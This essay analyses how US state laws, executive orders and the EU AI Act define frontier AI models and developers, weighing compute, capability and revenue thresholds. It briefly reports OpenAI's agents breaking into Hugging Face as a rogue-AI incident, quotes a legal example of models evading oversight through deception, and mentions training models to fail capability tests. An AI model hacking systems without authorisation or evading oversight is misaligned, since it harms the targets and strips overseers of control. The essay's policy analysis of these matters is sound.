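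On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some considerably fewer. They included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish said that people outside the company had generally overestimated its use of compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He acknowledged that publishing the information would hurt Anthropic somewhat competitively, but he thought the issue had become too important to keep the information secret.

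The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to backslashN, who cites a clarification McCandlish posted, so California's broader way of counting doesn't put these models over the threshold. The claim covers only "most" models, so some may still exceed the threshold. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's most powerful models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, used more than 10^26 operations and that several versions of the smaller Claude Opus used less. His earlier estimate for the Opus 4 models was about 3 × 10^26.

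A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under California law, so Anthropic doesn't have to publish the report that the state requires for each new frontier model, though it may publish one anyway. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU still presumes that it has high-impact capabilities.

### The case for using compute

The strongest practical reason to use training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts and prepare safety tests if the law is likely to apply. But compute used after pre-training is harder to plan precisely. A company may decide months later to add more reinforcement learning, and only then find that the added compute has made its model a frontier model.

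Compute is also easy to check. A regulator with access to the developer's records can compare an estimate based on parameters and tokens with one based on hardware. Testing for dangerous capabilities requires specialists, and the results depend on how hard they try to elicit them. The advantage is smaller for anyone without access to the records, as the mistaken estimates of Claude's compute show. In California, where no official confirms the developer's count, an error could go unnoticed for a long time.

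A high threshold exempts small companies. At $2 an hour for an H100, 10^26 operations cost about $112 million, which is more than almost all universities and most startups can afford. They can tell that they are exempt without hiring a lawyer. But the threshold will exempt fewer developers as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, which suggests that a law written for a handful of models will eventually cover many more. The Center for Data Innovation calls the resulting burden a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

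Finally, compute has tracked ability fairly well. Larger training runs generally give a lower pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that models have improved at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as loss has fallen. This evidence supports using compute to compare only models trained with similar methods, because better methods produce a better model from the same compute.

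### The case against using compute

Better methods are the most serious problem for a fixed threshold. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms, and he expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. Nesov estimates that methods that became available in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. He guesses that a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.0 once took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. If so, a developer could now train one with about 10^26, and one more small improvement would take such a model out of California's definition without making it less dangerous.

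Lowering the compute threshold would help lawmakers for a while, but it would also bring in old models. A 2023 model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations is much weaker than a 2026 model trained with 9 × 10^25, and any threshold low enough to keep up with the newest methods will cover both the old model and many harmless new ones. The EU can handle this better than the states can because it lets developers contest the presumption.

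Distillation gets around a threshold more directly. The Center for Data Innovation lists three other techniques that also produce cheap models with much of a larger model's ability. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, pruning removes parts of the network, and sparse upcycling turns an existing model into one that uses only some of its parameters on each token. Defenders of thresholds can answer that the original model was above the threshold, so its developer has already had to assess the risks. This is a good answer when the same company makes the smaller model and can carry over what it learned, but a poor one when an outside company trains a student model on the original model's answers, because that company may have no safety framework. New York's original clause would have covered some of these student models, but enforcing it would have required proving which model's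 answers each one was trained on.

The third problem is that none of the thresholds count computation at the time of use. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and it often does better with more time. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, and a user can make a model more capable after its release by paying for it to work longer.

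OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. This gain is a stronger objection to setting limits by loss than by compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies set common limits based partly on pre-training loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. The legal thresholds do count the operations in that stage, though the count doesn't show how much the model gained from them.

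Pre-training loss reflects improvements in pre-training methods, which a count of operations does not. However, it leaves out reinforcement learning, which the count includes. Neither measure reflects computation at the time of use. Defenders of compute can point out that long answers cost money every time, and that a company running its own model can monitor it for dangerous requests. Both points are weaker for open-weight models, which people can run on their own hardware without the developer seeing how they use them.

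These objections apply more strongly to American law than to the AI Act, because the EU uses compute only as a first filter and the Commission can correct any misclassification. In California, a model that the threshold misclassifies stays misclassified until the legislature changes the statute.

Efficient training also matters for proposals that go beyond reporting rules. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a group could train a dangerous model on fewer chips than planners had assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If they still take 10^26 operations, large clusters remain worth monitoring.

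### Anthropic's proposal to lower the American threshold

Anthropic supported Senate Bill 53, which sets a threshold of 10^26, but described that number as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers, according to IT之家. That threshold would match the EU's, and the example model, at 6 × 10^25, would count as a frontier model in the United States if a large developer had trained it.

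McCandlish supported the proposal with a case from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said that California's Senate Bill 53 had not covered the incident because the law relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, had already reported that the law didn't apply and that State Senator Scott Wiener called this a mistake. Even with a lower threshold, however, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident, because the law requires developers to report a loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury.

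McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He can't see other developers' data, but Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its models probably fall between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If he is right, the change would mainly bring in companies that the present threshold misses because they train strong models with relatively little compute. It would make less difference to a rival that already uses more than 10^26 operations for its best models.

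In October 2026, the investor David Sacks, whom President Trump had appointed as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, criticized a draft federal bill that treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. Sacks said Anthropic had written the bill. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

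He has a point about the number. At $2 an hour for an H100, 10^25 operations cost about $11 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and the price will probably fall. A revenue test like California's would exempt a startup from the heaviest duties, but the startup would still have to publish a report on each new model above the threshold. Anthropic recommends 10^25 for models from large developers. If lawmakers limited the lower threshold that way, it would cover more models from companies that are already large but add few new companies.

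Even a threshold of 10^25 operations would soon be outdated if methods keep improving. After two more threefold efficiency gains, a developer could match today's 9 × 10^25 model with 10^25 operations. McCandlish himself argues that policymakers should look beyond the size of single training runs to what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. California may be moving in that direction. In November 2026, its government published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to meet and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

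## Defining the frontier by capability

Lawmakers can avoid some of the problems with compute if they define frontier models by their capabilities. A relative definition covers models that are about as capable as the best of their time. An absolute definition covers models that reach a fixed level of ability, such as being able to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. People use "frontier" in both senses, and a model can meet one definition but not the other.

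### Relative and absolute tests

Suppose evaluators score models out of 100 on a test of hacking. A relative rule covers every model within 10 points of the best score at the time, and an absolute rule covers every model that scores at least 60. With invented scores, the two rules would classify models like this:

| Model | Score | Best score at the time | Relative rule | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
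| Best model of 2024 | 30 | 30 | Covered | Not covered |
| Best model of 2026 | 70 | 70 | Covered | Covered |
| The same model in 2028 | 70 | 95 | Not covered | Covered |
| Small, cheap model of 2028 | 62 | 95 | Not covered | Covered |

By 2028, the relative rule no longer covers the best model of 2026 because newer models are more capable, although the old model can hack as well as ever. It may be somewhat less dangerous, since defenders will have used newer models to find and fix the flaws it exploits. But the fixes help only where people install them, and many organisations run old software for years. They don't reduce the risk from biological weapons, because instructions for making a pathogen are just as useful after a better model comes out.

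The absolute rule has the opposite problem. By 2028 it covers a small, cheap model that is far behind the state of the art, and in time it might cover most of the models that businesses use. That may be the right result if the ability is dangerous. But duties that legislators designed for a few rich companies would apply to hundreds of smaller ones, and "frontier" would no longer describe the models covered.

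An absolute rule also requires someone to know which abilities are dangerous. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that developers can't easily predict what a frontier model will be able to do before they build it, and may not know even afterwards. A relative rule doesn't require a list of dangerous abilities, so it can cover a leading model whose most harmful use nobody has thought of yet. But it also covers some leading models that can do little harm, like the 2024 model in the table.

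A small change of wording can determine whether a capability standard stays fixed or rises as models improve. The May 2024 version of California's Senate Bill 1047 covered models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Because the year was fixed, the standard would not have risen, and models trained with less and less compute would have met it each year.

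### What companies and international bodies mean by "frontier"

Most voluntary definitions are relative. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes a common one: highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The article calls this "a moving relative benchmark". The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 use nearly the same words but cover systems as well as models, so signatories must also consider products whose tools and scaffolding make them much more capable than the underlying model.

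The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, set a higher threshold when it launched in 2023. It defined frontier models as large-scale models that *exceed* the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Taken literally, this covers a model only if it surpasses every existing model, and only until it counts as an existing model itself. A law with the same wording would therefore cover almost no model for long. The Forum presumably wanted to describe the next generation of models its members were building.

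AI companies' safety frameworks rely more on absolute tests. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" levels, and Anthropic has capability thresholds. A company whose model reaches one of these is supposed to act on it, even if every rival's model reached it earlier.

Companies have also decided when to test a new model by comparing it with their own earlier ones. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic did a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had assessed. It defined this as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase. An advantage of comparing a model with the company's own earlier ones, rather than with the best in the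 world, is that a company behind its rivals still has to test its own advances.

The Seoul commitments combine both kinds of definition. They define the AI they cover relative to the most capable models, and call for each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Covering only the most capable models is a sensible way to save effort, since they are the most likely to have dangerous new abilities. But a relative definition fails when a dangerous ability becomes common. A company that enters the market a year behind the leaders could truthfully say that it has no frontier model, even if its model gives as much help with a weapon as the best models did the year before.

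*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by capability and rejects any fixed threshold for parameters or training compute. Its definition is broader than the others because it includes models at the frontier of a specialised field, so the best protein-structure model could qualify, as well as agents, groups of agents and robots built on frontier models. Qiao and colleagues also expect the boundary to move with "tools, permissions and operating environments", which suggests that a system could cross it if an existing model gains new tools.

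A definition this broad works in a report, where it only has to identify the subject. But a company facing a fine would need to know how close to the best a model must be to qualify, and how narrow a "specialised" field can be, since every model would lead some field if fields were defined narrowly enough.

The 2022 text of ISO/IEC 22989, the ISO and IEC standard for AI vocabulary, has no entry for "frontier AI" or "frontier model". Those terms came into wide use only in 2023.

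### How the EU designates models and how developers can object

The EU made a relative definition legally binding. Under Article 3(64) of the AI Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if they match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The article doesn't specify a margin, how many models count as the most advanced, or which abilities to compare. If a model equals the best at mathematics but is far behind at programming, a lawyer could argue that it meets the definition or that it doesn't.

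Article 51 provides two routes to classification as a model with systemic risk. One is to have high-impact capabilities, which evaluators can establish with benchmarks and other technical tools, or which regulators presume from training compute. The other is a decision by the European Commission that a model has equivalent capabilities *or* an equivalent impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII:

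1. the number of parameters
2. the quality or size of the training data
3. the training compute, or related measures such as cost and energy use
4. the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
5. results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
6. the model's reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
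7. the number of registered end users

Only the benchmarks and evaluations criterion measures ability directly. Parameters, data and compute are inputs to training, and the number of users indicates how widely a fault could spread. The annex does not weight the criteria. Because equivalent impact is enough, the Commission could designate a popular model that is well behind the state of the art. It could also designate a distilled model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, below the compute threshold, if that model scored among the best.

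Article 52 lets a developer whose model passes the compute threshold contest the model's classification as posing systemic risk. The developer must submit its arguments with the required notification to the Commission, and show that, "exceptionally", the model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so a developer would naturally argue that its model is much weaker than the best ones and cite benchmark results as evidence. If the Commission rejects the arguments as insufficient, the model keeps its classification.

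A developer that used inefficient methods to train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations has a good case if the model scores far below the leading models of December 2026. A developer that reached the state of the art with the same compute has almost no case, however careful its safeguards, because the definition of high-impact capabilities depends on what the model can do.

Article 52 also lets the developer of a designated model request a reassessment, but only after six months and for objective, detailed and new reasons, which could include rivals' progress. It does not expressly offer this option for a model that regulators classified by presumption and other models later overtook. The presumption continues to apply to that model because its training compute never falls. In practice, therefore, the EU's relative definition does not drop old models automatically, which makes it safer than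 the relative rule in the hacking example but also more burdensome.

The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Customers and researchers should therefore be able to find out which models it has classified this way, even if they never see a developer's arguments.

### Dangerous abilities in Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used an absolute definition alongside its better-known compute thresholds. Besides broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters, a "dual-use foundation model" had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples:

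- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- evading human control or oversight through deception

A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to do these things, and safeguards did not exempt it. A chatbot that refused every question about weapons would still have been a dual-use foundation model if the underlying model could have answered them without the safeguards. This is a sensible rule for models whose safeguards users can remove, as they often can with open-weight models.

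*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the EU's definition as much broader than the American one because the EU does not require skill at dangerous tasks. A model that was the world's best at translation and poetry but had no skill in chemistry or programming could have high-impact capabilities under the EU's definition without being a dual-use foundation model under the American one. The EU also has no minimum size, whereas a model with 5 billion parameters that gave excellent help with a biological weapon would have been too small for the American definition.

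The order did not specify how much easier a model had to make weapons work for the difference to be substantial, or how to measure that difference. The reporting duties depended instead on the order's interim compute thresholds, so the capability definition alone never determined which companies had to report.

The executive order's definition did influence voluntary guidance. In July 2024, NIST published a draft of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which used the order's term. The guidance covers deliberate misuse, so it fits the order's examples about weapons and cyberattacks better than its example about models evading control. NIST issued a second draft in January 2025, days before President Trump revoked the order.

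### Covered frontier models in Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 also uses an absolute test, but only for cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model". The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do and to choose the threshold for that designation. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

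The order also told agencies to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

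A specialised hacking model could meet this test, while the world's best general-purpose model could fail it if its developer had removed most of its cyber skills. The order's test differs from the Center for American Progress's description of covered frontier models as general-purpose models that match the most advanced ones.

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and briefed selected companies on it three days later, but did not publish it. It covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, according to people briefed on the meetings and cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios reported that neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined, and a person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) the same.

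If these accounts are right, the framework narrowed the order's test in two ways. First, it added a relative condition, that a model be state of the art. Suppose a model passes the NSA's threshold in August and a rival releases a much better one in December. The older model still has the same dangerous capabilities, but it may no longer be state of the art, so it could drop out of the framework. Under the order's wording, it would stay covered until the NSA raised the threshold.

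The relative condition also makes it unclear which companies are covered. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the state of the art would be judged on cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks, and that the White House and developers might interpret "state of the art" differently. People familiar with the matter expected the term to include the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps none from SpaceX or Meta.

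The other change was to exempt open-weight models, which the order doesn't mention. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption might have made little difference at first, because open models were not yet as capable as the best closed American ones, but it is harder to justify as open models improve. A closed model's developer can withdraw it or block dangerous users after release, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, so testing before release matters more for an open model.

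Foreign models provide a practical argument for the exemption. A voluntary American framework was unlikely to bring in Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba, and a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called it the wrong tool for their models. Testing only American open models could have disadvantaged their developers without reducing access to comparable Chinese models. But the argument is weaker for an American open model that is better at hacking than any foreign alternative.

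The exemption may not have lasted. The Chinese news agency Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) stated from the start that open-weight models might later face review if they made a breakthrough in capability. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders did not know which models it covers.

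| Definition | What a model is compared with | Must the model be general-purpose? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(64) | The most advanced models | Yes | The developer notifies; the Commission can reject its arguments or designate |
| Order 14110 (revoked) | Tasks that pose a serious risk | Broadly, yes | The Department of Commerce was to set detailed conditions |
| Order 14409 | A classified threshold for cyber capabilities | No | The Director of the NSA |
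| August 2026 framework, as reported | The state of the art, plus national security risk; closed models only | Unclear | Unclear |
| Seoul commitments | The most advanced models | Yes | Each company |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | The most advanced existing models, which it must exceed | Yes | No formal decision |
| Qiao and colleagues | The best models in general or specialised fields | No | No formal decision |

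### Should the test be secret?

There are good reasons to keep a capability test secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, and the score would then show little about how the model handles unfamiliar problems. A developer that wanted to avoid designation could instead train its model to fail those tasks while keeping its other hacking skills intact. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. Hacking tests may also contain details of real vulnerabilities or reveal which attacks the NSA finds hard to stop.

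These reasons justify hiding the questions, and perhaps the exact scores, but not the definition. The government could announce that the definition covers models able to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help, and still keep every test question classified. Order 14409 classifies only the benchmarking process. It does not require officials to publish the voluntary framework or keep it secret.

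The definition is unpublished, so even companies that attended the August meeting have little to work with. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House did not let attendees scan or photograph the document. One source summed up the definition as "you know what I mean". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, which helps companies that have regular contact with officials. But the answer may change. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that classification gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its reviews without public notice or consultation.

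*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the biggest companies because officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. The secrecy may not harm a startup whose model is far behind the leaders, but a startup that has trained an unusually good hacking model has the most reason to know the threshold and may be the least likely to have seen it.

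The public can't check the results either. Customers won't know which tests the government ran or what counted as a pass, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so they can't use a government review to compare products. They also can't tell whether officials applied the same standard to rival companies. The government could fix part of this without disclosing the tests by publishing a list of designated models, as the EU requires.

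Secrecy matters more because participation is not purely voluntary. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the decision rested on no formal testing or agreed threshold for danger. Later in June, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Industry executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky. A cautious developer therefore has reason to submit any model that might qualify, which will include more models the less it knows about the definition.

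## Which companies count as frontier developers

A law that classifies models must also specify which company is responsible for each one. This is easy when one company trains a model and sells it under its own name, but a company may also pay another to train a model, a third may host it, and thousands more may fine-tune it or build products on it. California, New York and Illinois put the duties on whoever trained the model, and most of those duties apply only to companies with high revenue. The EU puts its duties on whoever brings the model to market, regardless of revenue.

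### California's two tiers

Under Senate Bill 53, a "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to do so. A company therefore qualifies as soon as it begins a large enough training run. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

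An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same owner. Affiliates' revenue counts, even from businesses unrelated to AI, so a corporate group with high revenue can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. Investment doesn't count, so a laboratory that has raised $3 billion but sells nothing stays in the lower tier. The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a startup whose revenue jumps from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028.

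Legislators added the revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller startups and first set it at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. By September 2025, they had raised it to $500 million in response to the bill's opponents, according to *SB 53* (2025) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report dangers.

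Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and add summaries of their risk assessments to each model's report. Every three months, they must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers break the law if they hide an incident, but they face no civil penalty under it, so in practice their reporting duties are not much stronger than a voluntary code. Their employees can still sue over retaliation.

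### New York and Illinois

New York's definitions are almost the same as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the matching revenue test, according to the National Law Review. The state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which excludes few commercial models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three state laws reach any developer whose frontier models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is based.

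New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California has no similar exemption, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. A private university in California that trained a frontier model would be a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer if its revenue exceeded $500 million.

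Illinois defines a frontier developer slightly more briefly than California does, but it requires more of large developers. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Many of the law's other main duties also start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

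| | California | New York | Illinois (engrossed version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Basic report on each model; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protections | Basic report on each model; incident reports within 72 hours | Basic report on each model; incident reports within 72 hours; whistleblower protections |
| Large frontier developers also | Safety framework, risk summaries | Safety framework, risk summaries, registration every two years, a share of the regulator's costs | Safety framework, risk summaries, yearly registration, a share of the regulator's costs, yearly audit |
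| Highest penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| University exemption | No | Yes, for academic research | No |

### The EU's "provider"

The AI Act uses the term "provider". According to the European Commission, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The EU also has two tiers, but they depend on the model. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from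 theft. A ten-person startup whose model was trained with 2 × 10^25 operations therefore starts with the same duties as Google.

The words "has one developed" matter when a company commissions a model. If a bank hires a contractor to train a model and then releases it under the bank's own name, the bank is the provider. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines confirmed that the contractor is not the provider. Under California's definition, either or both might be frontier developers, because the contractor trained the model and the bank arguably "initiated the training".

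A company can also become a provider without training a model. If a foreign developer releases a model outside the EU and another company builds it into a product for sale in the EU, the foreign developer is normally the provider. But if the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the company selling the product becomes the provider instead, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Companies that build on open-weight models therefore have reason to check the licence for such an exclusion.

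### When another company modifies the model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Most companies that change a model only fine-tune it, and the Commission doesn't want to treat each of them as the provider of a new model.

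If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for becoming a provider is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. The draft guidelines had set a much lower threshold of about 3 × 10^21 operations. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data, and the original provider keeps its duties.

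A retailer with $12 billion in annual revenue might download an open-weight model that its developer trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, then use another 10^24 operations to fine-tune it for customer service. At $2 an hour for an H100, the fine-tuning would cost about $1.1 million.

In the EU, the retailer would become a provider only if it used more than 5 × 10^25 operations, and it has used a fiftieth of that. If it didn't know how much compute went into the original, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^24, and it would still be well below. (A separate rule covers AI systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a company whose changes turn a system into a high-risk one may become the provider of that system.)

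California's statutory definition of a frontier model counts the compute from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. The retailer's version, a chatbot adapted to answer questions about refunds, therefore has a total of 1.51 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. If fine-tuning that version counts as training it, the retailer is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. It would then have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons.

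But the definition of a frontier *developer* is based on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The retailer itself has used 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold, so on this reading it is not a frontier developer.

| Rule | Compute that counts | Threshold | The retailer's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute known | 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 | Not a provider of the model |
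| EU, original compute unknown | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Not a provider of the model |
| California, counting everything in the model | 1.51 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Large frontier developer |
| California, counting only the retailer's compute | 10^24 | 10^26 | Not a frontier developer |

In the Lawfare article *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) writes that Airbnb might technically qualify as a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer service. Airbnb uses Qwen extensively. Curl thinks the statute seems to require counting the compute used to train the original model. But Alibaba hasn't disclosed that figure, so neither Airbnb nor the state could easily tell whether the total passed 10^26 operations.

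Curl relies on the definition of a frontier model. The phrase "the person has used" supports the opposite reading, because the phrase would add almost nothing to the law if everyone who fine-tuned a frontier model were a frontier developer. A court would therefore have good reason to exempt the retailer. New York's law uses the same phrase. Illinois's law omits it and refers to someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York, but it doesn't include fine-tuning among those activities.

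Curl warns that if everyone who fine-tunes were exempt, AI companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could fine-tune open-weight models and offer products at or near the frontier with little oversight. As a compromise, he suggests keeping the cumulative count but treating a company as a frontier developer only if developing AI is a sizeable business for it. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb.

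The statute gives this idea some support because it requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates so that "frontier developer" applies to companies that are "themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which the retailer plainly isn't. The legislature would still have to make the change.

Californian legislators had considered clearer rules for Senate Bill 1047. One version treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Another set the threshold at 25% of the original model's compute, according to thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The retailer would have been far below either threshold.

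The EU's rule also has a flaw, because its proportional threshold allows the most additional compute for modifying the most powerful models. A company could add 4 × 10^25 operations to the retailer's base model without passing the one-third threshold, even though that is four times the amount at which a new model is presumed to have systemic risk. Adding 10^25 operations would keep a company well under the threshold, but if it didn't know how much compute the original model used, the same amount would be three times the substitute threshold. Because the fraction is only an indicator, the Commission can also consider what the modification changed, which matters most when a company uses little compute to train an open-weight model to be better at hacking.

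### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should identify the large companies that develop the most powerful AI and regulate their conduct as a whole. The law could identify these companies by, for example, how much they spend on AI research and development.

The proposal assumes that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. It also assumes that much of the risk comes from how a company operates, including how well it guards its research and what it does with unreleased models. A rule that starts from a single finished model can easily miss that risk. Finally, the proposal assumes that only a few companies are at the frontier and that their spending distinguishes them from other companies.

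Events in 2026 strengthened the case for regulating companies rather than individual models. Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer's safety framework to cover only its frontier models, so the framework doesn't have to cover a leading model that Anthropic trains with fewer than 10^26 operations. The law also didn't apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A rule for companies could have covered both situations without anyone counting operations.

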